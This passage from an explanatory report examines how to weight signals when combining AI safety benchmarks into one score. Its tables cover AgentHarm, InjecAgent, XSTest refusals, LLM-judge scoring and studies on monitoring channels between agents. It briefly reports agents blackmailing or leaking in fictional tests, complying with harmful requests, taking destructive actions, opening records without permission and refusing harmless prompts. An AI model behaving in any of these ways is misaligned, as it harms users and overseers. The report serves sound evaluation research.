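Signals can also conflict because they relate differently to capability. Wang and colleagues found that models' average score on two tests of academic knowledge had a correlation of +0.60 with success at retail tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. If both relationships hold, a composite that rewards useful work and restraint would combine a signal that tends to rise with capability and one that tends to fall. However, the negative correlation is uncertain. It weakened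 to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the sample to 40 models, and the range of uncertainty included zero in both samples. They didn't repeat the retail tasks on the larger sample.

AgentHarm and a separate test of jailbreak resistance agreed most closely, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for knowledge. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so this fits the MultiJail result.

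### An example with four models

Four of the models that Wang and colleagues tested show how much the weights can matter. These are older models, so the example is not evidence about current ones.

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | Score, equal weights | Score, weights 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
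| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

With equal weights, the last three models rank in the order GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o, Claude-3-Haiku. Giving AgentHarm a weight of 0.6 reverses that order. The scores are plain weighted averages, since all three signals run from 0 to 1, but standardising the signals across the 18 models first gives the same two rankings.

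The order changes at AgentHarm weights below 0.6. If the other two signals share the remaining weight equally, Claude-3-Haiku passes GPT-4o at 0.40 and GPT-4.1-nano at 0.42, and GPT-4o passes GPT-4.1-nano at 0.52.

None of the four models dominates another, but o3-mini comes close. It ranks first until AgentHarm has 89% of the weight or InjecAgent has 79%, so the weights matter little to someone who only wants the best of the four. If o3-mini isn't an option, the choice depends on which danger matters more. GPT-4.1-nano would suit a company whose agent reads a lot of email from strangers, and Claude-3-Haiku would suit one that worries about harmful requests from its own users.

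Claude-3-Haiku also refused 60% of the harmless but alarming prompts in XSTest, compared with 30% for o3-mini and at most 15% for any other model. Adding this signal would move Claude-3-Haiku down again. However, among the 17 models with both scores, AgentHarm safety and refusal of harmless prompts were almost uncorrelated (−0.01). The strong conflict seen in refusal tests may not extend to agents carrying out harmful tasks.

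### Why shortlists make conflict worse

A buyer usually compares a few good candidates, and signals conflict more within a shortlist than in the full list. Discarding dominated options removes those that are poor at everything, which help create a positive correlation in the full list. McClelland's argument about discarding these options came from the decision researcher J. Robert Newman and two colleagues, who also expected conflict because improving one quality often worsens another, as when faster transport is more expensive.

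With only two signals, an undominated option that scores higher than another on one signal must score lower on the other. With more signals, an option can make up for a weakness on one by scoring well on any of the others, so each pair of signals conflicts less. If all pairs of k signals have the same correlation, it can't be lower than −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three signals and −0.14 for eight. McClelland simulated sets of undominated options with three or more signals and found that the average correlation was always close to this minimum. He also cites a Massachusetts school board that considered six ways to divide a fixed budget among four subjects. The average correlation between the subjects' budgets was −0.33, the minimum for four.

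The 18 models that completed all three of Wang and colleagues' main benchmarks show the same effect. Eleven are dominated by at least one other model. Removing those leaves Llama-3.1-8B, Nova-Lite, Qwen-2.5-72B and the four models in the example. The table gives the rank correlations before and after the removal.

| Pair of signals | All 18 models | 7 undominated models |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 0.39 | 0.39 |
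| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 0.02 | −0.43 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | −0.22 | −0.96 |
| Average | 0.06 | −0.33 |

Among the undominated models, those that best resist planted instructions are almost exactly those that carry out the most harmful tasks. Across the full list, this tendency is weak. An evaluator who checks the correlations on a long list of agents, finds no serious conflict and then uses equal weights to choose from a shortlist may be relying on correlations that do not hold within the shortlist.

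McClelland's remedy is to get the order of importance right. Suppose the undominated options lie on a quarter circle, so that the squares of their two scores add up to 1, and the correct weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Equal weights pick an option with 89% of the highest possible value, while swapping the correct weights picks one with 60%. Any weight between 0.6 and 0.9 on the more important signal gives at least 95%. In Newman's comparison of 24 cars, equal weights missed the best car, but weights based only on the order of importance (11 for the most important attribute, 10 for the next, and so on) picked it. People who can't agree whether deception should have a weight of 0.5 or 0.7 may still agree that it matters more than overconfidence, which could be enough to pick a good option.

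### Suppressors

Sometimes the best weight for a signal is negative even though the signal isn't itself a sign of danger. This can happen when the signal is what statisticians call a suppressor, a variable that predicts the outcome poorly on its own but improves the prediction by cancelling out an irrelevant part of another variable.

An agent may refuse harmful requests because it recognises danger or because it is reluctant to do anything at all. Suppose that only recognising danger prevents incidents, and that refusals of harmless requests reflect only reluctance. Subtracting the rate of refusing harmless requests from the rate of refusing harmful ones would then give a better measure of how well the agent recognises danger.

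For two standardised signals with validities r₁ and r₂ and a correlation of r with each other, the best weight for the second is

(r₂ − r × r₁) / (1 − r²)

If refusing harmful requests has a validity of 0.5, refusing harmless ones has a validity of 0, and the two have a correlation of 0.7, then the best weights are 0.98 for refusing harmful requests and −0.69 for refusing harmless ones. The table compares four ways of using the two signals.

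| Method | Validity |
|---|---|
| Add both refusal rates, equally weighted | 0.27 |
| Use only refusal of harmful requests | 0.50 |
| Subtract refusal of harmless requests, equally weighted | 0.65 |
| Best weights | 0.70 |

An evaluator who treats every refusal as a sign of caution would add the two refusal rates and lose more than half of the available validity. Checking each rate's own correlation with incidents wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the rate of refusing harmless requests has zero correlation with them. A regression with enough agents would give that rate a negative weight. But someone who understood why the two rates were correlated could get most of the benefit by subtracting the harmless-request rate from the other, without fitting any weights.

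A suppressor has to be correlated with the signal it corrects. Refusing harmless requests meets this requirement for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, where the correlations were about 0.7. It doesn't meet it for AgentHarm in Wang and colleagues' data, where the correlation was almost zero. Neither study had incident records, so neither could show whether refusing harmless requests acts as a suppressor. With few agents, a regression will also produce negative weights by chance, so a surprising negative weight needs a plausible explanation and a test on held-out agents.

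### What fitting cannot decide

In the suppressor example, the only aim was to predict incidents, and that determined how to treat harmless requests. Most evaluators also care about harmless requests for their own sake. A person who asks how to kill a Python process and gets a refusal misses out on useful help, even though no incident follows. If the criterion is a count of incidents, it leaves out that loss, so the fitted weights won't reflect it however much data there is.

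A criterion can include the loss, but someone has to decide how large it is. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. Raising its refusal rate for harmful requests by one percentage point prevents 0.1 harmful acts on average. Lowering its answer rate for harmless requests by one point refuses about 100 more of them. A score that weights the two percentages equally therefore counts one harmful act as being as bad as about 1,000 needless refusals. That may be far too low for helping to make a biological weapon and far too high for writing an insult.

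Fitting the weights to a panel's overall verdicts leaves the trade-off to the panel. Its members make that trade-off each time they compare a strict agent with a helpful one, and the regression estimates how much strictness they will give up for more helpfulness. Another panel with different priorities would produce different weights from the same signals, and both sets of weights could predict their own panel's verdicts on new agents very well.

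Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any total. Artificial Analysis justifies its unequal weights by the severity of the harms, and people can dispute that reason by arguing about how bad the harms are.

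## When do equal weights fail to give signals equal influence?

A ranking can fail to reflect its stated weights even when the evaluator has justified them carefully. A signal's influence on the ranking depends on its weight, how much the agents differ on it, and how it correlates with the other signals.

Suppose five agents have refusal rates between 0.90 and 0.99 on harmful requests and ignore planted instructions at rates between 0.20 and 0.80. The table shows three equal-weight averages of the two signals. The average in the last column uses points, with 5 for the best agent on each signal and 1 for the worst.

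| Agent | Refusing harm | Ignoring planted instructions | Raw average | Standardised average | Average rank points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.80 | 4.5 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.590 | −0.27 | 2.5 |
| F | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.810 | 0.47 | 3.0 |
| G | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.855 | 0.03 | 3.5 |
| H | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.600 | −1.03 | 1.5 |

The raw average ranks the agents G, D, F, H, E. This is also their order on planted instructions, so refusal has no effect on the order even though it has half the weight. Standardising gives D, F, G, E, H, and rank points give D, G, F, E, H.

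A signal's effective weight measures its actual influence on the composite. It is the covariance between the weighted signal and the composite, divided by the composite's variance, and the signals' effective weights add up to 1. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace the idea to the psychometric work of Stanley and Wang in 1968. The two signals in the table are uncorrelated, so each one's effective weight is its share of the composite's variance. In the raw average, refusal has an effective weight of 2.5% and planted instructions 97.5%. After standardising, each has 50%.

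The raw average may still be the right choice. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indexes that rank countries, points out that weights in a sum are trade-offs and don't measure importance. With equal weights on raw rates, one percentage point of refusal is worth one point of resistance to planted instructions. If the evaluator wants that trade-off and the agents hardly differ on refusal, refusal should hardly affect the ranking. But H carries out ten times as many harmful requests as D, and the raw average counts that as a gap of only nine points. An evaluator who cares about the tenfold difference could use the logarithm of the failure rate instead.

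### What each repair loses

Standardising also sets a trade-off between the signals that nobody chose. The standard deviations in the table are 4.2 points for refusal and 26.4 for planted instructions, so one point of refusal is worth 6.3 points of the other signal. Adding a sixth agent that refuses only 0.60 of harmful requests and ignores 0.53 of planted instructions increases the spread in refusal. One point of refusal is then worth only 1.6 points of the other signal, and G moves above F even though neither agent has changed.

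Another common fix, min-max scaling, gives the worst agent 0 and the best agent 1 on each signal. The scale depends only on those two agents, so one outlier can distort it. In the example, including the sixth agent would make one point of refusal worth 1.5 points of the other signal instead of 6.7.

For comparisons over time, the OECD describes taking the average and standard deviation from a fixed reference year. An evaluator could likewise calculate them from a fixed reference group of agents. Adding new agents would then not change existing scores, although the choice of reference group would still determine the trade-off between signals.

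Standardising can also inflate noise. Suppose every agent would refuse 98% of harmful requests in the long run, and the evaluator tests each with 100 prompts. Chance alone gives the measured rates a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. This noise would make up about 0.3% of the variance in a raw average with the planted-instruction signal, but half of it after standardising. Before rescaling a signal that hardly varies, an evaluator should check whether repeated tests put the agents in the same order.

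Ranking the agents on each signal limits the effect of outliers but discards the distances between their scores. The one-point gap in refusal between D and E counts as much as the six-point gap between F and G. Ranking also amplifies noise, because agents that differ only by chance are still ranked from first to last.

Rank points also depend on which candidates are compared. The OECD handbook gives an example by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, in which seven indicators rank four countries. On each indicator, countries get from 3 points for first place to 0 for last, and the totals are 13 for a, 12 for b, 11 for c and 6 for d. If d is removed, the totals become 6 for a, 7 for b and 8 for c, which reverses the order of the three.

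### Correlations change influence too

Two equally weighted signals with the same spread have equal effective weights, but with three or more signals, correlations can still make the effective weights unequal. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who standardises scores for publications, teaching and administrative work and weights them equally. If teaching and administrative work have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, they each have an effective weight of 39%, while publications have 23%.

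An effective weight can be negative. In the sum of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard scores, OR-Bench-Hard had a third of the stated weight, but its effective weight was −23% because its scores tended to fall as the other two rose. Paruolo and colleagues consider negative shares hard to interpret. They prefer to measure a signal's influence by the average fraction by which the composite's variance would fall if the signal were held fixed. When the relation between signal and composite is linear, this fraction equals their squared correlation.

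They applied this measure to six published indexes. The United Nations' 2009 Human Development Index gave school enrolment a weight of 1/9 and income per person a weight of 1/3. The two had almost the same influence, at 0.81 and 0.84, because all the index's components were strongly correlated. The paper calls such weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had the same weight of 2/7, but holding one fixed would have removed about two-thirds of the index's variance, while holding the other fixed would have removed less than a tenth.

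For five of the indexes, they also calculated which weights would have produced the influence the designers stated. For four of those, at least one weight had to be negative. If higher values of a safety signal mean safer behavior, a negative weight would reward agents for behaving worse, and balanced influence does not justify that. Evaluators can instead publish the effective weights beside the stated ones.

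### When a language model supplies the scores

Many safety signals are grades from a language model, which adds another source of unequal influence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judge models that check several responses to the same prompt against a list of criteria. The judge's score for each criterion is its log-probability of answering "yes" minus its log-probability of answering "no". Each response's average score over the criteria determines its rank. In the main tests, the correct ranking is by the number of criteria each response satisfies, according to labels.

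A judge may use a wide range of scores for one criterion and a narrow range for another. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's gain, Δ, as its mean score on responses that satisfy it minus its mean score on responses that don't. In an equally weighted average of K criteria, satisfying criterion k therefore adds Δₖ/K on average. If one criterion has a gain of 20 and another a gain of 4, satisfying the first raises the composite score five times as much on average.

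One fix is to use the labels to rescale each criterion so that unsatisfied responses average 0 and satisfied ones average 1. The table shows the percentage of response groups that each method put in exactly the right order. The last column shows a method that Fan and colleagues propose.

| Judge and data set | Raw scores | Gains equalised | Scores clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3 | 70.3 | 77.2 |
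| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9 | 12.4 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9 | 79.1 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 42.1 |

Even with the correct labels, equalising the gains made the rankings worse in all four cases, again because of noise. If the scores for both criteria in the example vary at random by about 2 points, dividing by the gains leaves variations of 0.1 for the first criterion and 0.5 for the second. The second, hesitant criterion, on which the judge is least reliable, then adds the most noise.

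Unequal gains still cause errors when the worse response satisfies the high-gain criteria, though they help when the better response does. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the raw scores ordered 86.4% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the worse response and 99.0% when it favoured the better one.

The clipping method limits extreme scores without changing the gains. It divides all the scores for a prompt into a low and a high cluster and uses the median of each as a floor and a ceiling, so no single criterion can decide the ranking by itself. The ceiling accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Across the four cases, clipping only from above ordered 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 for clipping on both sides. When Fan and colleagues used the averages as a training reward, a model's score on a writing test rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw averages and to 52.2 with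 clipped ones.

They also compared equal, official and learned weights in ten settings (two judges, each with five ways of processing the scores). PointRubric's official weights are 3 for "hard" criteria and 1 for "soft" ones. This test also used those weights to define the correct order, so they were right by definition. Yet compared with equal weights, they lowered accuracy in four settings, left it unchanged in two and raised it in four. The judge's gain, Δ, turns a stated weight of 3 into 3Δ, and a larger weight also increases the effect of the judge's errors.

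The learned weights came from a small neural network that reads the judge's scores and the type of each criterion. They raised accuracy in nine settings and lowered it by 0.19 percentage points in the tenth. The gain was 5.2 points when Qwen3.6-27B's scores counted only as yes or no, but around half a point in several other settings. Fan and colleagues note that learning the weights requires a labelled data set and a training procedure, and that learned weights are prone to overfitting. Clipping needs no labels. Clipped scores with equal weights gave higher accuracy than raw scores with learned weights for Mistral-7B (80.2% against 76.2%), but slightly lower accuracy for Qwen3.6-27B (81.0% against 81.4%).

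### When a signal has the wrong sign

A scaling error gives a signal too much or too little influence, but a sign error makes it push the score in the wrong direction. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) show how much damage a sign error can do. They asked nine language models ten separate questions about each item in a data set and combined the ten answers, each a number from 0 to 1, into one score.

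In MNLI, one of the data sets, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The score was supposed to be high when it does not follow, but several questions, such as whether the sentences share many words, tend to get high answers when it does. A plain average therefore counts evidence that the sentence follows as evidence that it does not.

The table compares the plain average with a logistic regression on the same answers, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.62 to 0.66 for random guessing on these data.

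| Data set | Plain average | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.462 | 0.912 |
| BoolQ | 0.844 | 0.857 |
| PubMedQA | 0.813 | 0.835 |

On MNLI, the average did worse than guessing. The regression recovered the lost information by giving large negative weights to the questions that pointed the other way. On the other two data sets, where the questions mostly pointed the same way, the regression beat the average by only about 0.01 to 0.02.

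Sun and colleagues also reversed the signs on MNLI by hand before averaging. This raised the result from 0.51 to 0.82, so someone who understood the questions could have recovered much of the loss without fitting any weights. The remaining gap suggests that the sizes of the weights mattered too.

The regression had about 525 MNLI examples for ten weights, far more cases per weight than anyone has when fitting weights across agents. Even so, only five to seven of the ten weights kept the same sign when the researchers repeated the fitting on different samples. Fitting improved the results from a badly oriented set of signals, but the learned combination ranked cases better than a single direct question to the model in only four of 25 pairings of model and data set.

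### Is a sum the right form?

Even with the right signs and scales, a weighted sum lets enough good results make up for any bad one. The OECD handbook gives the example of two countries, one with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other with four scores of 6. Both sets add up to 24, but their geometric means (the fourth root of the product of the four scores) are 2.1 and 6.

The table applies four rules to three invented agents. The veto rule excludes any agent that scores below 0.40 on avoiding destructive actions and ranks the rest by average score.

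| | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harm | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Ignoring planted instructions | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Truthfulness | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Avoiding destructive actions | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| **Average** | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| **Geometric mean** | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| **Minimum** | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| **Average with veto** | excluded | 0.70 | 0.75 |

J ranks first under the average, although it takes a destructive action in nine out of ten tests. L ranks first under the geometric mean and the veto, and K ranks first under the minimum.

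Using an agent's lowest signal score as its composite score gives the strongest protection against a single weakness, but it leaves out everything else about the agent. The minimum also falls as an index includes more signals. If an agent's true score is 0.90 on every signal and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03, its lowest measured score will average about 0.87 with four signals and 0.85 with 18.

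The geometric mean still allows trade-offs, but the lower a score is, the more the other scores must rise to offset a further drop in it. The United Nations adopted it for the Human Development Index in 2010 so that a good result on one component would no longer fully make up for a bad one on another. The geometric mean needs positive scores, so it can't be used on standardised scores, about half of which are negative. It also needs a meaningful zero, because a score of zero on any signal makes the whole result zero.

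A veto is the easiest rule to explain, but its results depend heavily on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.55 would also exclude L. At 0.40, an agent scoring 0.39 is excluded and one scoring 0.41 is not, even if the difference is noise.

The OECD also describes a method that compares agents in pairs and adds up the weights of the signals on which each one does better. These weights do express importance, because the size of an advantage doesn't matter. But for the same reason, the method would rank J first. J beats both K and L on three of the four signals, and its score of 0.10 on the fourth counts against it no more than 0.49 would.

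The choice of rule can change a ranking a lot even when the weights stay equal. In the handbook's comparison of 23 countries on technology, South Korea came fifth with a sum, ninth with pairwise comparisons and 16th with a geometric mean.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), a framework for testing agents that search company records, combines a sum with a penalty. It gives each agent one score for its answer and another for how it found the evidence. The second score matters because a plausible answer can hide a poor search. In one case, two language-model judges gave 0.90 and 0.85 to an answer that said a page didn't exist. The page did exist, but the agent had never opened it.

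The framework takes a weighted sum of the two scores and multiplies it by (1 − v)², where v is the rate of rule violations across the agent's tool calls. Violations include opening records that the person in the question had no permission to see. A violation rate of 25% leaves 56% of the weighted sum, 50% leaves 25%, and 75% leaves 6%. In Flynt's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the violation rate on questions about what a particular employee could have known was 12.4%, and the penalty lowered the average score on them from 0.468 to 0.359.

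Good answers can't cancel this penalty, but it depends on how often the agent violates rules, not on how serious the violations are. One violation in ten calls lowers the score by 19%, while one in a hundred lowers it by only 2%, even if that one call leaks the whole customer database.

The minimum and the geometric mean also give rare disasters little influence when a signal is a rate. An agent that wipes a database once in 1,000 tasks scores 0.999 for avoiding it, which will rarely be its lowest score. A veto can use a much stricter threshold, but checking whether an agent meets it takes many runs. If an agent causes no disaster in 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a disaster.

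## Which did better when both were tried on AI systems?

When researchers have tried simple and learned weights on the same AI data, learned weights have usually done slightly better where there were many cases per weight or where the signals differed a lot in quality. Elsewhere the two have done about equally well. None of the comparisons below ranks agents by the harm they later caused. They cover written responses, journal articles, forecasts and the channels that agents use to send each other messages, and most had hundreds or thousands of cases. The closest test on whole AI models is Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study of 192 models, in which equal weights did better by one statistical criterion and unequal weights by another.

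### Cases per weight

The comparison most like the psychologists' comes from research evaluation. In *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, Thelwall and Mohammadi (2026) had a range of language models grade 2,780 articles from six health and life science fields, using only titles and abstracts. Some models graded both with and without example articles in the prompt, so each article received 23 scores. They compared the plain mean of these scores with a weighted sum. A search algorithm chose non-negative weights to maximise the sum's rank correlation with a criterion. They fitted the weights on nine-tenths of the articles, tested them on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had served as the test.

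They used two imperfect criteria. One was Thelwall's own grade for each article, although he is not an expert in any of the six fields. The other was the submitting department's average grade in the UK's 2021 national research assessment, used because the assessors' grades for individual articles have been deleted. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Field | Thelwall's grades: mean | Thelwall's grades: fitted weights | Department averages: mean | Department averages: fitted weights |
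|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.387 | 0.403 | 0.151 | 0.118 |
| Public health | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.291 | 0.276 |
| Allied health professions | 0.489 | 0.494 | 0.395 | 0.410 |
| Psychology and neuroscience | 0.515 | 0.519 | 0.531 | 0.552 |
| Biological sciences | 0.456 | 0.467 | 0.309 | 0.319 |
| Agriculture, food and veterinary | 0.547 | 0.525 | 0.327 | 0.310 |
| All six together | 0.463 | 0.497 | 0.369 | 0.400 |

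Within single fields, the fitted weights did better in eight of the 12 comparisons, but the average difference was almost zero. Each fit had about 450 articles for 23 weights, or about 20 per weight, the ratio at which Dawes expected regression to start catching up. With all six fields combined, there were more than 100 articles per weight, and the fitted weights did better by about 0.03 on both criteria. Some of that gain may come from differences between the fields, since weights fitted to all the articles can favour models that happen to give higher grades to the better-graded fields.

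Comparing the fitted weights with the plain mean is also slightly unfair, because models whose grades vary more have more influence on the mean. Averaging each article's rank across the models removes that difference in influence. Measured against Thelwall's grades, the fitted weights did better than the average rank in only three of the six fields.

Thelwall and Mohammadi consider the plain mean safer, partly because the fitted weights did much worse on some of the tenths used for testing. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a tenth of one field is only 50 articles, and a correlation of 0.45 measured on 50 articles has a standard error of about 0.11 whatever the weights are. The plain mean would probably have done badly on some tenths too. Their other reason, that anyone can calculate a mean without a criterion, is stronger.

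Forecasting offers far more cases for each learned weight. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 language-model forecasters into 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 questions about real events that all its members had answered with probabilities. They tested whether combining two weaker forecasters could beat the strongest one in the group. They used a weighted sum and learned its two weights from separate training data. At least one weaker pair beat the strongest forecaster in 11 groups, and at least one came within 5% of its error in all 16. Each group had about 70 weaker pairs on average, so this doesn't mean that a typical pair would do so well.

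Peng and colleagues report that learning the weights mattered to these results. They also cite Douven's 2026 study of 15 language models, in which logistic regression and neural networks combined forecasts better than the classical rules did. But forecasts have to be the right size as well as in the right order. The two learned weights don't have to add up to 1, so the fit can also correct forecasts that are too cautious. For example, weights of 0.6 and 0.6 turn forecasts of 70% and 80% into 90%, where a plain average gives 75%. That can reduce the error a lot, but multiplying every agent's safety score by 1.2 would not change their ranking.

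### Signals of uneven quality

Learned weights can help more when some signals are much better than others. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, studied this by drawing 100 random panels of five language-model judges from ten models and comparing ways to combine their ratings of the same news summaries, chatbot replies and translations. The methods learn their weights from the judges' ratings alone, so Ahn could use all the human ratings to test them.

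AGORA applies a latent-trait model with the judges in the place of test questions. The chance that a judge gives a response a rating of at least k is

1 / (1 + e^(−(αθ − βₖ)))

where θ is the quality of the response, βₖ reflects how strict the judge is about that rating, and α is the judge's reliability, meaning how sharply its ratings respond to quality. The fitting alternates between estimating the quality of the responses and estimating the reliability of the judges. A judge's influence on the result is roughly proportional to α², so a judge half as reliable as another gets about a quarter of the weight. A judge that rates at random gets almost none.

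The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings, for samples of 50 responses and for each full data set.

| Method | Summaries: 50 | Summaries: 1,600 | Replies: 50 | Replies: 360 | Translations: 50 | Translations: 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| AGORA's model, equal weights | 0.527 | 0.551 | 0.713 | 0.703 | 0.445 | 0.435 |
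| AGORA's model, learned weights | 0.540 | 0.564 | 0.723 | 0.718 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
| Full AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in whether the judges are weighted equally, so they give the cleanest comparison. Learning the weights raised the correlation by 0.004 to 0.015. The full method raised it a little more by also using related ratings, such as coherence, to help estimate relevance.

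Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, did worse than the plain mean on all three data sets with 50 responses and better on all three at full size. It treats the ratings as unordered categories and estimates separately how often each judge gives each rating to responses of each true grade. On a five-point scale, that takes 20 numbers per judge, while AGORA needs five. A learned method can therefore do worse than the mean because it has too many numbers to estimate, even when one with fewer beats the mean on the same 50 responses.

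Ahn also derives how many responses are needed before learned weights beat the mean. This number is inversely proportional to the square of the variation in reliability between judges, so doubling the variation cuts it to about a quarter. In simulations with five judges whose reliabilities had a coefficient of variation of at least 0.26, learned weights beat the mean in at least 93% of trials with only 25 responses. Unequal quality had the same effect in Sun and colleagues' test, where learned weights won easily because several signals had the wrong sign. The effect was smaller in Fan and colleagues' tests, where many of the gains were around half a percentage point.

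AGORA can learn from so few responses because it assumes that all the judges measure the same thing and make mistakes independently. Under that assumption, a judge's agreement with the others is evidence that it is reliable. But judges that share a bias also agree, and Ahn acknowledges that the combined score inherits that bias.

The assumption suits some parts of a safety index better than others. If five language models grade each transcript for deception, an evaluator could reasonably learn weights for the five graders, possibly from thousands of transcripts. Learning weights across tests of deception, jailbreak resistance and leaked passwords would be a mistake, because a deception test uncorrelated with the others would lose its weight, as it does with the first principal component.

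### Fitting in one setting and testing in another

The comparison closest to agent safety slightly favoured equal weights. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which several agents pass messages to one another. For example, a customer-service agent might consult a database agent before a supervisor approves a refund. They ranked the channels between agents by how much harm a corrupted message would do, so that a company could monitor the riskiest ones first.

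Each channel had eight signals. Six described its position in the network, for example whether messages had another route. The other two measured how much worse the system did its ordinary work when the channel was removed or its messages were blanked out. The researchers converted each signal to ranks within each system, gave it the sign they expected, and averaged all eight. The learned alternative was a logistic regression with shrinkage, which used the same ranks and was fitted to counts of successful attacks through each channel.

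The test used three language models and five layouts for connecting the agents, holding out one layout at a time. It measured the share of successful attacks that passed through the monitored channels, averaged over different amounts of monitoring. The equal-weight average scored 0.650 and the regression 0.630. The difference is well within the regression's margin of error (0.585 to 0.672), so the result is effectively a tie, although only the regression needed attack data.

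The small number of layouts and the change of layout both put the regression at a disadvantage here. The layouts have at most 41 channels between them, or 123 across the three models, and weights that suit a chain of agents may not suit a hub with spokes. With only the two signals about ordinary work, the regression scored 0.641, almost matching the plain average of the same two. Adding six more signals, each with its own weight, lowered its score to 0.630, though this drop is also within the margin of error.

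The equal-weight score benefited somewhat from attack data. The researchers dropped two of their 11 candidate signals partly because adding them covered few or no additional successful attacks. The comparison is fair because the regression used the same eight signals, but an evaluator without attack data might have kept worse ones.

### Learned weights against a judge's overall verdict

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains for learned weights in this group of studies, but it compares them with unaided judgement instead of equal weights. The researchers collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 data sets and had 21 language models choose the better response in each pair. Each model also compared the two responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy and length. For each model and data set, the researchers then used logistic regression to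 learn how to weight the model's 87 answers to predict the data set's labels.

On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and each of the 21 models improved on average. The table gives the average over the 21 models for some of the data sets.

| Data set | Pairs used for fitting | Overall verdict (%) | Learned weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 860 | 65.1 | 94.4 |
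| MT-Bench, human labels | 2,317 | 62.1 | 78.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 2,131 | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| RewardBench | 3,361 | 87.5 | 87.3 |
| JudgeBench | 463 | 73.2 | 70.9 |

The 29-point gain on RM-Bench is mostly an artefact of how the researchers chose the pairs. They used only pairs in which the correct response was plain and the incorrect one was longer and more heavily formatted. A regression could do very well by learning to prefer the plain response, but those weights would fail on pairs where the better response was elaborate. Without RM-Bench, the average gain falls from 5.5 to 4.0 points.

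JudgeBench, where learned weights did worst, mainly tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Nine of the ten models that started above 80% lost accuracy, including one that fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. All seven that started below 65% gained. A strong model can work through a mathematics problem before giving its verdict, and a weighted sum of answers about clarity and rigour probably doesn't capture all of that work. There were also only about five training pairs per weight.

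Within a data set, learned weights also gained more when they were fitted to more labels. Cao and colleagues repeated the fitting with fewer labels for four of the models. The average gain was 0.4 points with 32 labels per data set, 3.2 with 256, and 4.8 with all of them. Retraining the model itself, which adjusts far more numbers, did worse than learned weights for all four models with 256 labels, but better for three of them with all the labels. Using only the six most heavily weighted attributes, with their weights refitted, gave between 70% and 87% of the gain from all 87 weights.

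The training and test pairs always came from the same data set, which matters because preferences differed between data sets. In one, people or models tended to prefer the wordier response, while in another the less wordy response was usually the right one. Weights learned on the first would give wordiness the wrong sign on the second. No equal-weight sum could suit both, and it isn't obvious what such a sum would mean when the 87 attributes include both "verbosity" and "conciseness".

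The study also shows that choosing a language model as judge can amount to choosing weights. An evaluator who asks a model for one overall safety grade gets its weighting of the attributes as well as its assessment of each one. The researchers excluded two models that often favoured a response because of its position. When two of the remaining models chose different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the individual attributes that both answered consistently, though agreement was lower on some of the most important ones, such as whether the final answer was correct (66%). In another comparison, two models that had answered at least 20 attributes consistently and agreed on all of them still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. One version of Google's Gemma weighted following instructions above correctness, and an older version weighted empathy above correctness.

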